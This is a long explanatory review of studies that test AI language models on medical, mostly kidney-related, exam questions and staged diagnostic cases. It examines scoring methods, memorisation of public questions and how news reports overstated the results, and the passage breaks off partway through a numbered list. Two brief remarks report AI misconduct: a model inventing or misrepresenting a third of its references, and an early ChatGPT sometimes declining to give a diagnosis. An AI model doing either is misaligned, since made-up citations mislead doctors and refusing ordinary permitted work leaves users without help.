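The 2012 guideline was still current when the visitors took the test in May 2025, and its replacement was not yet final in late October 2026. In a newsletter that month, KDIGO called the new guideline "forthcoming" and invited doctors to a session on its proposals at a kidney congress in Denver on 22 October. A week later, Soliman, Soliman and colleagues (2026), in *Acute‑on‑chronic kidney disease (AoCKD)*, still described the guideline as a draft subject to expert feedback.

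Questions about the basic definition are the least likely to need new answers. Soliman and colleagues write that the definition of AKI still depends mainly on creatinine and urine output, despite the markers added in the draft. Someone who learned in 2012 that a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours counts as AKI would probably still answer correctly. The answer to a question about which earlier creatinine value to use as the baseline is more likely to change, because the draft chapter on which KDIGO (2026) invited comments gives an order of preference for choosing one.

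Treatment and prevention have changed more. KDIGO lists new or revised recommendations on giving fluids, on kidney injury after contrast and on when to start and stop dialysis. In DocWire News' *AKI Approaches and ASN Kidney Health Guidance*, Dr Liu, a member of the group revising the guideline, recalls how much attention contrast received in 2012 and notes that several trials have appeared since. A doctor who had followed those trials might have rejected an answer that the 2012 text supports. If the Marburg test included such a question, that doctor would have lost marks for being up to date.

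Any corrections to the answer key would be unlikely to remove the gap, since the visitors missed nearly eight questions on average and an outdated key could hardly explain more than a few of those mistakes. But corrections could change the models' ranking. If one answer changed, the four models with full marks would each lose a point, and a model whose only mistake had been choosing the new answer would overtake them.

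### New questions about familiar facts

The Marburg team wrote the questions for this study and gave them to the models before the congress opened, so the models' training data is unlikely to have included these exact questions. This is a strength of the study, because a model may score well on a test that has been online for years if its training text included the answers. Future studies that reuse the test cannot count on this advantage, since the full questions are now in the paper's supplementary file.

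The models had very probably processed many versions of the facts behind the questions. Besides the English guideline, KDIGO's website offers a slide deck, a German summary and complete translations into Chinese and Italian, and textbooks and lecture notes repeat the same thresholds. The models' scores show that they could find the right fact for a new question in German and apply it to a short case. That takes more than memorising an answer key, but it is no evidence of how they would handle a patient whose problem the guideline does not cover.

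It hardly matters to someone looking up a threshold that the model learned it from a public document, but it matters more when comparing the model with people, who had to answer from memory. On a ward, a doctor who has forgotten the line between stage 2 and stage 3 can open the guideline on a phone. The Marburg study had no group of doctors who were allowed to do this, so it cannot show how much a chatbot would help beyond the guideline itself.

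## Other examinations in kidney medicine and general medicine

The Marburg test had only 15 questions and used models from April 2025. Longer and newer examinations suggest that good models typically score around 90% on medical multiple-choice questions. But two models that got full marks in Marburg scored only 60–70% on questions for kidney specialists. Scores can also fall by 25 percentage points or more when researchers change the answer options.

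### Board questions for Japanese kidney specialists

Each year the Japanese Society of Nephrology sets multiple-choice questions for kidney specialists renewing their certification, who need at least 60% to earn credit. A team at St. Marianna University in Kawasaki has used 209 of the questions from 2014 to 2023 to compare successive models.

Noda, Yuasa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of o1 pro and GPT-4 in Self-Assessment Questions*, tested GPT-4 and o1 pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, in December 2024. GPT-4 passed two of the ten annual papers and o1 pro passed all ten. Kitano, Masaki and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, then gave the same questions to two newer reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two comparison models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran GPT-5 in August 2025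 and the other three in April 2025.

| Questions | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o1 pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (209) | 51% | 63% | 70% | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| Recall (108) | 49% | 62% | 73% | 83% | 86% | 89% |
| Interpretation (56) | 50% | 61% | 66% | 75% | 77% | 82% |
| Problem-solving (45) | 58% | 67% | 67% | 84% | 87% | 91% |
| Without images (169) | 53% | 62% | 72% | 82% | 83% | 89% |
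| With images (40) | 43% | 68% | 63% | 78% | 85% | 80% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered every Marburg question correctly. A model that is right 70% of the time would get 15 out of 15 only about once in 200 attempts, so the Marburg questions were very probably easier for these models than the Japanese ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made one mistake in Marburg, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by 21 points on the Japanese questions. Ten of the 209 questions were about AKI. GPT-5 got nine of them right, Gemini 2.5 Pro eight, and the other two models in that study seven each. Ten questions are too few to rank the models, but these scores don't suggest that AKI is an especially easy subject.

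The reasoning models also did clearly better, a difference the Marburg test could not show. GPT-5 correctly answered 44 questions that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o correctly answered only seven that GPT-5 missed. But GPT-5 is also a newer model, and Kitano and colleagues caution that the improvement may come as much from its size or training data as from its reasoning.

Five of the six models did best on the problem-solving questions, where they should have done worst if they could do little more than recall facts. Every model except GPT-4 did worst on interpretation questions, which ask what a set of findings means, though for GPT-5 the gap between interpretation and recall is small enough to be due to chance. The problem-solving questions may require less problem-solving than their label suggests, because two of the researchers assigned the categories by reading the questions, and every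 question came with answer options.

Images made no consistent difference. GPT-5 scored 9 points lower on questions with a biopsy picture, scan or diagram, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher. There were only 40 such questions, so neither difference is strong evidence of an effect. A correct answer to an image question also does not prove that the model used the image. Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025) summarises a stress test in which six leading models often answered such questions correctly after the researchers removed the pictures.

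All four models in the later study missed the same 15 questions, and many of these were about Japan. For example, in a question on the Japanese hypertension guideline, the models counted obesity as a major risk factor. This matches international standards, but the Japanese guideline leaves obesity out of its risk tiers. The Marburg questions may have been easier for models because they followed an international guideline rather than local rules. Neither Japanese study had nephrologists answer the questions, so the pass mark is the only human standard for comparison.

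### German licensing questions

German medical students sit a first state examination, the M1, after the preclinical part of their degree. *Comparative analysis between the performance of ChatGPT and medical students*, by Leufkens, Pons-Kühnemann and colleagues, reports a test at the University of Giessen. In it, 143 students, most of whom had taken that examination about six months earlier, answered ten M1 questions from 2024. Their median score was 7 out of 10, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller version of GPT-4 each scored 9.

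The researchers suggest that forgetting may have lowered the students' scores. It probably explains little of the gap, because the students averaged 67.7% and candidates in the actual examination had averaged 66.8% on the same questions. However, the students may have remembered some of the questions, which would have offset the effect of forgetting.

All three models missed the same kidney question, on how a blood pressure of 150/95 most likely increases a 53-year-old woman's urine output. The models and 64 of the students chose increased filtration in the cortex, the kidney's outer layer. The correct answer, which 50 students chose, is increased blood flow in the medulla, the inner layer. When blood pressure rises, the cortex keeps its blood flow and filtration fairly steady. Flow through the medulla rises more and weakens the salt gradient that draws water back out of the urine. The models'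 answer seems obvious to someone who knows that higher pressure pushes more fluid through a filter but overlooks how the kidney compensates.

Leufkens and colleagues take this as a possible sign of systematic gaps in what models understand. One question is weak evidence for that, particularly as all three models came from OpenAI. The test was also too short to separate the models. Earlier researchers had found a gap of nearly 18 percentage points between GPT-4 (94.0%) and GPT-3.5 (76.4%) on a paper from the M2, the later and more clinical state examination.

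Kirchberger gives those figures in *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures* (2026), and also tested newer models on a complete M2 paper of 316 questions, including those with images. In November 2025, GPT-5 Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both built for speed, each answered 91.5% correctly. Their accuracy was 98.9% on the questions students found easiest, but on the hardest it fell to 78% for GPT-5 Instant and 81% for Gemini.

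Each model made 27 mistakes, 16 of them on the same questions. If the mistakes had been independent, the expected overlap would have been two or three questions (27 × 27 ÷ 316). Much of the overlap is presumably due to some questions being hard for any model, but it still makes a second model a less reliable check on the first.

The paper also reports a combined score of 95.6% for a system in which a slower model, GPT-5 Thinking, retried the questions that GPT-5 Instant had missed. This score overstates how well the system would do in practice, because Kirchberger used the answer key to choose which questions to retry, and doctors have no answer key for real questions. The slower model also could not turn any correct answers into wrong ones, because it retried only the missed questions.

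### Case questions and recall in one examination

A Chinese qualifying examination in prenatal ultrasound allows a more direct comparison of recall and reasoning, because it mixes several types of question on one subject. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) gave the examination's 125 questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4 and two doctors, a chief physician with more than 15 years in the field and an attending physician with five to eight. The chief physician scored 89.6% overall, the models 84–86% and the attending physician 80%, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

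| Question type | Questions | Chief physician | Attending physician | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 21 | 90% | 90% | 90–95% |
| Matching related terms | 16 | 94% | 94% | 94–100% |
| Single case | 20 | 95% | 65% | 60–70% |
| Linked questions on one developing case | 47 | 94% | 77% | 89–96% |
| Select-all | 21 | 71% | 81% | 57–81% |

The models matched or beat both doctors on recall, but on single cases they scored 25 to 35 points below the chief physician. The researchers conclude that models are useful sources of knowledge but not yet ready to reason independently about patients.

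The results on the linked questions suggest the opposite. These questions add information as a case develops, so they should require at least as much reasoning, yet all three models did well on them and Grok-4 scored slightly higher than the chief physician. There were also more than twice as many linked questions as single cases. On the single cases, Grok-4 got 14 right and the chief physician 19. In an exact paired test, a gap of five questions can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if the chief physician also got right every question that Grok-4 did. The attending physician got 13, about the same as the models, so a score in this range isn't good evidence of an inability to reason. The gap on single cases may be real, but confirming it would take more cases and more than one expert.

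### Changing the answer options

Other researchers alter familiar examination questions, most simply by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". Suppose a patient's creatinine has tripled, and the options are no AKI, stage 1, stage 2 and "None of the other answers". A test-taker who knows that a threefold rise means stage 3 can reject the first three options, but one who only looks for the most plausible stage will probably pick stage 2.

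Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this change to questions from MedQA, a widely used collection based on the US medical licensing examination. Of 100 questions, they kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that no other option was right. Every model lost accuracy, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. GPT-4o lost 36.8 percentage points and Llama 3.3 lost 38.2, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 lost only 16.2 and 8.8 (for DeepSeek-R1, a net loss of six questions out of 68).

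*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, the newest model in a test of this kind, on 400 MedQA questions. GPT-5.2 scored 90.5% when the correct answer was among five options and 65.0% when "None of the above" replaced it. GPT-4o fell from 85.5% to 51.0%, much as in the earlier study. On difficult published cases with four options, GPT-5.2 fell from 78.5% to 50.7%.

These losses probably overstate the weakness of current models. The *CLEAR* team made GPT-5.2 answer immediately, without reasoning first, and the earlier results suggest that reasoning models do much better. The team also doesn't report having a clinician check the altered questions. Bedi's team did have its own altered questions checked, and discarded nearly a third of them, so some of GPT-5.2's "wrong" answers may have been defensible. No doctors took the *CLEAR* questions either. They might also lose marks, because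 people who have sat many examinations expect one of the listed answers to be correct.

Even so, the tests reveal a weakness that ordinary examinations miss. In a further *CLEAR* experiment, the models could choose "I don't know" as well as "None of the above". GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases, although it was often wrong. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found that accuracy dropped clearly when no option was correct or when models had to judge several statements in one question.

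Removing the options entirely has a larger effect. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 questions with and without options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the options were removed. GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, scored highest of the models without options, but still much lower than it did with them. Part of the drop may come from questions that make little sense without options, such as those asking which of several statements is true. Another part must come from losing the help that options give.

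### Questions that models may have memorised

Most of these examinations are public, so models may have memorised some of the answers during training, whereas the Marburg questions were new to the models.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorisation by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the missing question. A second model judged whether the result matched the original. The best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. This doesn't prove memorisation, because a distinctive set of options can reveal the subject. But the 12 models did score an average of 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others, and the gap was 14.5 points when they answered without options.

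Memorisation is unlikely to account for most of the models' marks. For every model, the questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct were the largest group, at between 56% and 71% of the total.

The Japanese board questions are also online. Noda and colleagues therefore checked the 40 questions from 2022 and 2023 separately and found that o1 pro still beat GPT-4, by 72.5% to 47.5%. Their figures imply that o1 pro scored 83% on the older questions. The 11-point difference could be due to memorisation, harder recent exams or chance (p is about 0.11). The check cannot show which, because o1 pro's training data ran to October 2023 and could have included many of the newer questions too.

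### Scores near the ceiling

Models now do so well on some examinations that they have little room to improve. The best MedQA score in the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal was 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports 97.4% for a Gemini model on US licensing questions. Models are approaching similar scores on specialist examinations, with GPT-5 reaching 92.8% in *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*.

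The Marburg average of 90% is therefore ordinary for a good model, and several of the models included in it have better successors. Examinations with hundreds of questions are good evidence of a model's medical knowledge. When researchers give the same questions to successive models, as the Kawasaki team did, the results also measure progress, provided the newer models weren't trained on more of the answers.

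A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model's explanation is sound. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 matched or beat senior trainees on an orthopaedic examination, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented their source, even where the answer was right and the reasoning otherwise sound. Examinations also supply the facts of the case and a list of possible answers, so they cannot show whether a model would come up with the right diagnosis on its own.

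## Written cases revealed in stages: the source of the claim about weak diagnosis

Doctors get a patient's findings piece by piece, and have to think about what might be wrong before any test results arrive. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this sequence with written cases. News reports contrasted the Marburg scores with a figure from this study, a failure rate above 80% for differential diagnosis. An answer counted as a failure unless the model marked every correct option on a list of possible conditions and no wrong ones. When near misses earned partial credit, the same answers scored about 75%.

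### How the researchers ran the cases

The researchers, most of whom work at a Boston hospital network, took 29 vignettes from the professional edition of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work that publishes interactive teaching cases online. Independent experts write the cases, and other experts review them. Each case first gives the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, then the physical examination and laboratory results. Along the way, readers answer select-all questions, in which several options may be correct.

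There are five kinds of question. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), the team's earlier study based on the same manual, explains what each one asks. A differential diagnosis question gives several conditions and asks which the doctor cannot yet rule out from the patient's account and the examination alone. Testing questions ask for suitable next steps, and management questions ask for suitable treatments. A final diagnosis question comes after the test results. Miscellaneous questions cover medical knowledge related to the case but not necessarily to this patient.

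In the 2026 study, 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI worked through every case three times. The work ran from January to December 2025, so the newest models were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0. The 16,254 responses come to 258 questions per model per run, or about nine per case. Each new question came with the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier answers. The researchers switched off web search and left optional reasoning settings off.

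The models received the questions exactly as printed in the manual and replied in free text. One of nine medical students then matched each reply to the manual's options and marked it against the answer key.

Marc Succi, the senior author, describes a more interactive test than the paper does. In TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, he says that a model has to order its own laboratory tests and then gets information based on them. The paper describes fixed cases that continued in the same way whatever the model had answered. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the models received the next batch of information even if they had failed at the differential diagnosis.

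In the invented kidney case, a model would receive the bladder scan even if it had never mentioned the prostate. The scores for final diagnosis therefore don't show how often a poor first list would have led to the wrong tests and then the wrong diagnosis.

### Results by type of question

Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, depending on the model. Rao and colleagues compared the kinds of question with a regression, a statistical model that here also accounted for some questions being harder than others. According to HealthDay, they compared the other kinds of question against testing questions.

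| Type of question | Accuracy compared with testing questions | Share not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 8 points lower | Above 80% |
| Diagnostic testing | Reference | In between |
| Management | 5 points higher | In between |
| Miscellaneous | 8 points higher | In between |
| Final diagnosis | 13 points higher | Below 40% |

Differential diagnosis was 21 percentage points less accurate than final diagnosis. The ranking of tasks by accuracy was similar across models. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the best, scored 5 points lower on differential diagnosis than on testing.

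The press release adds that most models improved when they had laboratory results and images as well as text. But in the paper, only seven of the 18 models that could process images did significantly better on questions that included one, and the other 11 showed no clear difference. The questions with images were also different from those without, so the ones with an X-ray or a heart tracing may have been easier. The researchers call the gains limited and inconsistent.

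### What counted as a failure

The failure rate is the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. A model passed a select-all question only if it selected every correct option and no incorrect ones.

Suppose the differential diagnosis question about the 74-year-old man with kidney injury listed ten conditions, and the answer key counted five of them as still possible. One model marks all five and adds heart failure, which the key excludes. Another marks four and omits the prostate. A third marks the five wrong conditions and none of the right ones. The first two got nine of the ten options right and the third got none, but all three count as failures. For this patient, the second model's omission is far more serious than the first model's addition, because the prostate is the cause. Both the failure rate and a count of correct options would treat those two errors as equal.

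All-or-nothing scoring turns small error rates into large ones. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole list right about 20% of the time (0.85^10 ≈ 0.20) and fails about 80% of the time.

| Options judged correctly | Whole list right, 5 options | Whole list right, 10 options | Whole list right, 15 options |
|---|---|---|---|
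| 75% | 24% | 6% | 1% |
| 85% | 44% | 20% | 9% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 46% |

To get eight out of ten such ten-option lists completely right, a model would have to judge almost 98% of the options correctly. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which real mistakes are not. If they cluster in a few hard cases, more of the other lists will be perfect, so the table gives only a rough idea of the effect.

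The published figures fit this pattern. *Clinical performance of AI models*, a commentary on the physician Peter Attia's health website, puts accuracy on differential diagnosis at around 75% across the models and explains that this measure, unlike the failure rate, gives partial credit. The accuracy and failure rate describe the same answers, and they could not both be true if accuracy were also all-or-nothing. Rao and colleagues define what earns full credit but do not state how much a nearly correct answer earned. In the 2023 study, a model got a point for every option on which it agreed with the answer key. If the newer study scored answers the same way, a model with 75% accuracy would fail more than 80% of questions with as few as six options.

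Partial credit can be very generous, which is a good argument for strict marking. If only three of ten conditions belong on the list, a model that selects none of the ten still scores 70%, because it correctly leaves out the other seven. An accuracy of 75% may therefore be unimpressive, depending on how many options were correct.

It matters more to a patient whether the list includes the true cause and the dangerous alternatives. Other researchers score lists by whether they contain the right diagnosis. In a *Science* study summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, OpenAI's o1 listed the right diagnosis for 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases. This result is not directly comparable with the Boston team's because the cases were different, but a model could plausibly do well by that measure and still fail most of the Boston team's questions.

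### How the figures changed on the way to the news

The paper's text describes the failure rates for differential diagnosis as "often exceeding 0.80". According to the press release, all of the models failed more than 80% of the time. HealthDay and Hall (2026), in *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning*, also report failure rates above 80% for every model.

Both wordings may be right. The paper's chart splits the failure rates by the patients' age and sex, so "often" could refer to these subgroups. For example, a model's failure rate might be below 80% for children but above 80% over all the cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* also mentions failure rates of 100% for some models in certain scenarios.

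The figures for final diagnosis are harder to reconcile. According to the press release, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But HealthDay and Hall give failure rates of less than 40%, which would allow success rates just above 60%. *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time*, a Euronews report by Iraola Iribarren (2026), gives success rates from around 60% to over 90%, depending on the model.

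The 90% in the press release probably includes partial credit and the 80% does not. If so, comparing them mixes two ways of marking. The table compares the two tasks on each scale separately. Its partial-credit figures are approximate and come from Peter Attia MD, and the range for final diagnosis also covers management.

| Marking | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | about 75% correct | about 85–95% correct |
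| All or nothing | less than 20% correct | more than 60% correct |

The models do worse on differential diagnosis either way, but the trade press reported the two figures that were furthest apart. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* and Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) both paired a success rate above 90% with a failure rate above 80%. The Medical Economics article recasts the researchers' argument as a claim that this gap separates a search engine from a clinician.

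Some headlines also dropped the word "differential". Someone who reads that AI fails at "primary patient diagnosis" 80% of the time will probably think a chatbot names the wrong disease for four patients out of five. Succi was more exact in an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, saying the models failed at "getting the full list".

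### How the PrIME-LLM score works

Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs, or PrIME-LLM. They wanted a measure that rewards balanced ability, because a good average can hide a serious weakness in one part of the work. The score ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. (The paper is inconsistent about last place, which another passage gives to Claude 3.5 Haiku.)

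The researchers calculate the score by drawing five axes from a central point, one for each kind of question, and marking the model's accuracy on each. Joining the marks produces a five-sided shape. The score is the area of this shape divided by the area for a model with 100% accuracy on every axis.

The formula follows from school geometry. Neighbouring axes are 72 degrees apart, so each pair encloses a triangle with an area of ½ × a × b × sin 72°, where a and b are the two accuracies. Adding up the five triangles and dividing by the full-scale area cancels the constant, ½ × sin 72°. This leaves the average of the products of neighbouring accuracies:

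score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

A model that scores 88% on all five axes gets 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77, even though its results are perfectly balanced. The score therefore behaves much like accuracy squared. Squaring the lowest and highest overall accuracies, 0.81 and 0.90, gives 0.66 and 0.81, close to the published range of 0.64 to 0.78.

The researchers count the wider spread of scores as an advantage, since plain accuracy bunches the models together. But squaring would stretch a gap of 9 points to about 15 even if every model were perfectly balanced. It also stretches the random error in roughly the same proportion, so two models are no easier to tell apart. The two measures rank the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order.

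PrIME-LLM penalizes uneven scores across domains only slightly. Peter Attia MD gives the example of a model that averages 85% while scoring 50% in one domain, and suggests that PrIME-LLM would expose the gap. If that model scores about 94% in each of the other four domains, its PrIME-LLM score is 0.715. A model with 85% in all five domains scores 0.7225, less than 0.01 higher.

The order of the axes also affects the score. A model with 90% in three domains and 60% in two has an average of 78%. It scores 0.612 if the two weak domains are next to each other and 0.594 if they are not. A perfectly balanced model with the same average scores 0.608, slightly less than the unbalanced model in the first arrangement.

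In the study itself, imbalance between question types barely lowered the typical model's score. Calculated from the regression's average differences between question types, the reduction is less than a tenth of a point if the axes follow the order in which the paper lists them, and less than half a point in any order. According to the commentary on Attia's website, differential diagnosis significantly lowered the composite scores, but it did so only as a low score would lower any average.

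Unlike plain accuracy, PrIME-LLM gives each kind of question equal weight, however many questions of that kind there are. An ordinary average of the five accuracies would do the same and would be easier to interpret. The simplest way to find out whether a model is weak at differential diagnosis is to look at its accuracy on those questions.

### Reasoning models and other models

The 11 models that the researchers classed as reasoning models averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, against 0.67 for the other ten. Because of the squaring, this 9-point gap corresponds to about 5 points of ordinary accuracy. The researchers estimated the accuracy gap at 4 points in a regression on individual questions.

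The reported p-value for the difference, about two in a trillion, comes from counting each model's three runs as separate observations. Those runs used the same model and cases, so they add little independent evidence. Counting each model once still leaves a gap of about five times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The cause is less certain. Every model in the study released after February 2025 is in the reasoning group, so the comparison is partly between newer and older models. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, was among the top six. The study counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus as reasoning models, but under its rules they ran without their optional extended reasoning. It is therefore hard to tell from this result how much the extra steps help.

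Nine of the Marburg models were also tested in this study, possibly in different versions, and their ranking changed considerably. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash got full marks in Marburg but were near the bottom here, while GPT-4.5, which tied for last in Marburg, was in the leading group. The Marburg test was too short to rank the models reliably, so this is only weak evidence that knowledge tests and staged cases require different abilities. Still, a hospital could not have used the Marburg scores to predict which model would handle these cases best.

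### How doctors might have done

No doctors took the test. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this and write that they did not design the study to compare models with people. Yet in their discussion they conclude that the gap between differential and final diagnosis "highlights how differently these systems process information compared with physicians". The study can't support that conclusion without doctors' answers to the same questions, because doctors might show the same gap.

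Doctors might well fail most of the lists too. By the earlier calculation, a doctor who agreed with the answer key 85% of the time on each of ten options would also fail about 80% of the lists. Only one version of a list counts as correct, though good doctors may differ on what belongs in it. In the Chinese ultrasound examination, even the chief physician did worst on the select-all questions. That was only one person, but it suggests that experts also lose marks because of this format.

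Peter Attia MD raises the same objection and points to research in which models matched or beat doctors on other diagnostic tasks. The Boston study doesn't contradict those results, because a failure rate of 80% could be worse than, similar to or better than a typical doctor's.

### Settings, public cases and grading

Switching off optional reasoning probably lowered some models' scores. The researchers wanted to measure a common baseline, and they acknowledge that the results do not show the best the models can do. Search, clinical guidelines, calculators and other tools might have helped. In Medical Economics, Succi defends the choice of ordinary models, arguing that patients and most doctors are far more likely to use ChatGPT or Claude than a specialised medical system.

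This is a good reason to test general-purpose models, but a weaker reason to disable features their users have. People who ask a chatbot about a symptom can often use web search or extended reasoning, so the results apply best to those who use neither.

Public cases, by contrast, would have raised the scores, because models could have memorised the answers. In 2023, Rao and colleagues noted that 34 of the manual's 36 cases at the time were online by September 2021, early enough to be in the training data of every model tested since. Memorisation cannot explain the failures, but it could explain part of the success at final diagnosis, if a model had learned which disease each patient had but not the exact list of options that the key accepts.

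Grading is a smaller problem. In the newer study, only one student graded each response, deciding whether the model's own words matched a given option, whereas in the 2023 study two people scored every answer and found no discrepancies. But different students usually graded a model's three runs, and the overall scores varied little between runs, so the students were probably fairly consistent. Strict marking magnifies their mistakes. If a grader misread one option in 100, about 10% of perfect ten-option lists would count as failures, but this would lower a true success rate of 20% only to about 18%.

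The number of cases limits the precision more, and running each case three times does not help. If each case had one differential diagnosis question, a success rate just under 20% would mean about five complete lists out of 29. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 29 is 6% to 36%. The true failure rate on cases of this kind could therefore be somewhat below 80% for many of the models, but would still be high.

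Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* contains a largely favourable review by Susana Manso García, a general practitioner who works on AI for a Spanish society of family doctors. She praises the systematic design and the large number of models and responses. Her reservations include the use of public cases, the subjectivity of student graders and a summary score that few others have validated.

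Manso García also considers the cases closer to practice than traditional multiple-choice tests, and takes the study as evidence that good results on closed questions may not carry over to clinical reasoning. Revealing the cases in stages does bring them closer to practice, but this study's questions were closed too. The models had to sort a list of conditions they were given, while a doctor with a new patient has to think of the possible conditions.

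### Whether differential diagnosis is the weakest step

Even without the 80% figure, there is evidence of a real weakness. Differential diagnosis had the lowest accuracy even with partial credit. It also had the lowest accuracy in the 2023 study, where ChatGPT scored 60.3% on it and 76.9% on final diagnosis. The pattern has now appeared over three years in models from five companies. The researchers are very probably right that differential diagnosis is the hardest step for these cases and this kind of question.

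The reason for the gap is less clear, because two things change between the differential and the final diagnosis. The model gets more information, and it no longer has to judge a whole set of possibilities. Arya Rao, who led the study, attributes the gap to the first change, saying in the press release that models struggle at the start of a case, "when there isn't much information". The second change could produce much of the gap by itself. To separate the two, the researchers could ask for the single most likely diagnosis at the start as well as at the end. A model that answered well at the start would have more trouble with lists than with missing information.

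The paper also gives a more specific explanation, that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" while doctors keep several possibilities open. A model that did this would produce lists that were too short, but the failure rate counts lists that are too long in the same way. Separate counts of missed and extra conditions would test the explanation directly. They would also help doctors, who need to know whether a model tends to overlook diseases or suggest too many.

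Succi goes further in Healthcare Innovation and blames the weakness on the architecture of language models. He considers it an inherent limit because the models predict patterns and need as much information as possible to do so. He also tells Medical Economics that differential diagnosis has not improved much in three years.

The partial-credit scores suggest more progress than that. They rose from 60% for ChatGPT in January 2023 to about 75% for the models of 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough, because the manual's cases have since been updated and the earlier study left out every question with an image. Some of the improvement may also come from fewer refusals, since the ChatGPT of 2023 sometimes declined to give a diagnosis. Final diagnosis improved too, so the gap between the two steps has not closed. The persistent gap could reflect a limit in the architecture, but it would also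 appear if lists were harder for anyone to get right.

The practical argument for caring about the first list is stronger. Succi points out in TechTarget that heart failure and asthma can cause similar symptoms, and that the doctor's list determines which tests will tell them apart. He tells Hall that someone who starts from the wrong list may order 20 unnecessary tests before reaching the right answer. Peter Attia MD adds that a model with 90% accuracy on final diagnosis is wrong in one case in ten, and that a good list of alternatives would let a doctor catch the mistake.

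A list can delay a patient's diagnosis by leaving out something important, or lead to a needless test by including something irrelevant. In the study, the models' lists usually differed from the experts' in at least one place. It is not known how often these differences would have caused either problem, because every model received the same results next, whatever it had listed.

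## Diagnosis and treatment decisions in written kidney cases

The models in the Boston study sorted conditions that the MSD Manual had already listed. In studies of kidney disease, researchers have asked models to supply the diagnosis or the plan without such a list. Strong models often name the right disease, but they are less dependable when a patient has several linked problems or when the question is what to do next. Experienced nephrologists disagree about some of those questions too.

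### Naming the disease without options

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) used complex kidney vignettes with open questions, mainly to test whether a model's suggestions help doctors. They also report how the model and the doctors did alone. GPT-5 had the right diagnosis among its top three 77.1% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the 44 doctors working without AI.

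That gap of 40 percentage points is about as wide as the one in Marburg, and this time three-quarters of the doctors were nephrologists. They worked without the other resources they would have in a clinic, which probably lowered their score. The team had also chosen GPT-5 because it did best of the 11 models they tried on pilot kidney cases, according to TrialX's *Reasoning enrichment with feedback*, a registry entry for the trial.

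In a German study, current models also diagnosed published kidney vignettes with high accuracy, but clear differences appeared on complex diagnoses with several components. Researchers presented the study at the annual congress of the German Society of Nephrology, and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Wie Sprachmodelle bei komplexeren nephrologischen Diagnosen abschneiden* (2026) reported on it in November. The differences were probably between models. If so, simple cases may be too easy to tell good models apart, as the Marburg questions were. As in Boston, the models may have memorised some of the published cases.

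### What a diagnosis with several parts demands

A patient in another study shows why several components make a case harder. Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, included the published case of a patient with nephrotic syndrome who suddenly developed nocardiosis. In general terms, a doctor treating such a patient has to work through four steps:

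1. Recognise the syndrome. In nephrotic syndrome, the kidneys' filters leak large amounts of protein into the urine and the patient's body swells. The name describes a pattern that several diseases can produce.
2. Find the disease behind it, often by taking a sample of kidney tissue. Doctors treat many of these diseases with steroids or other drugs that suppress the immune system.
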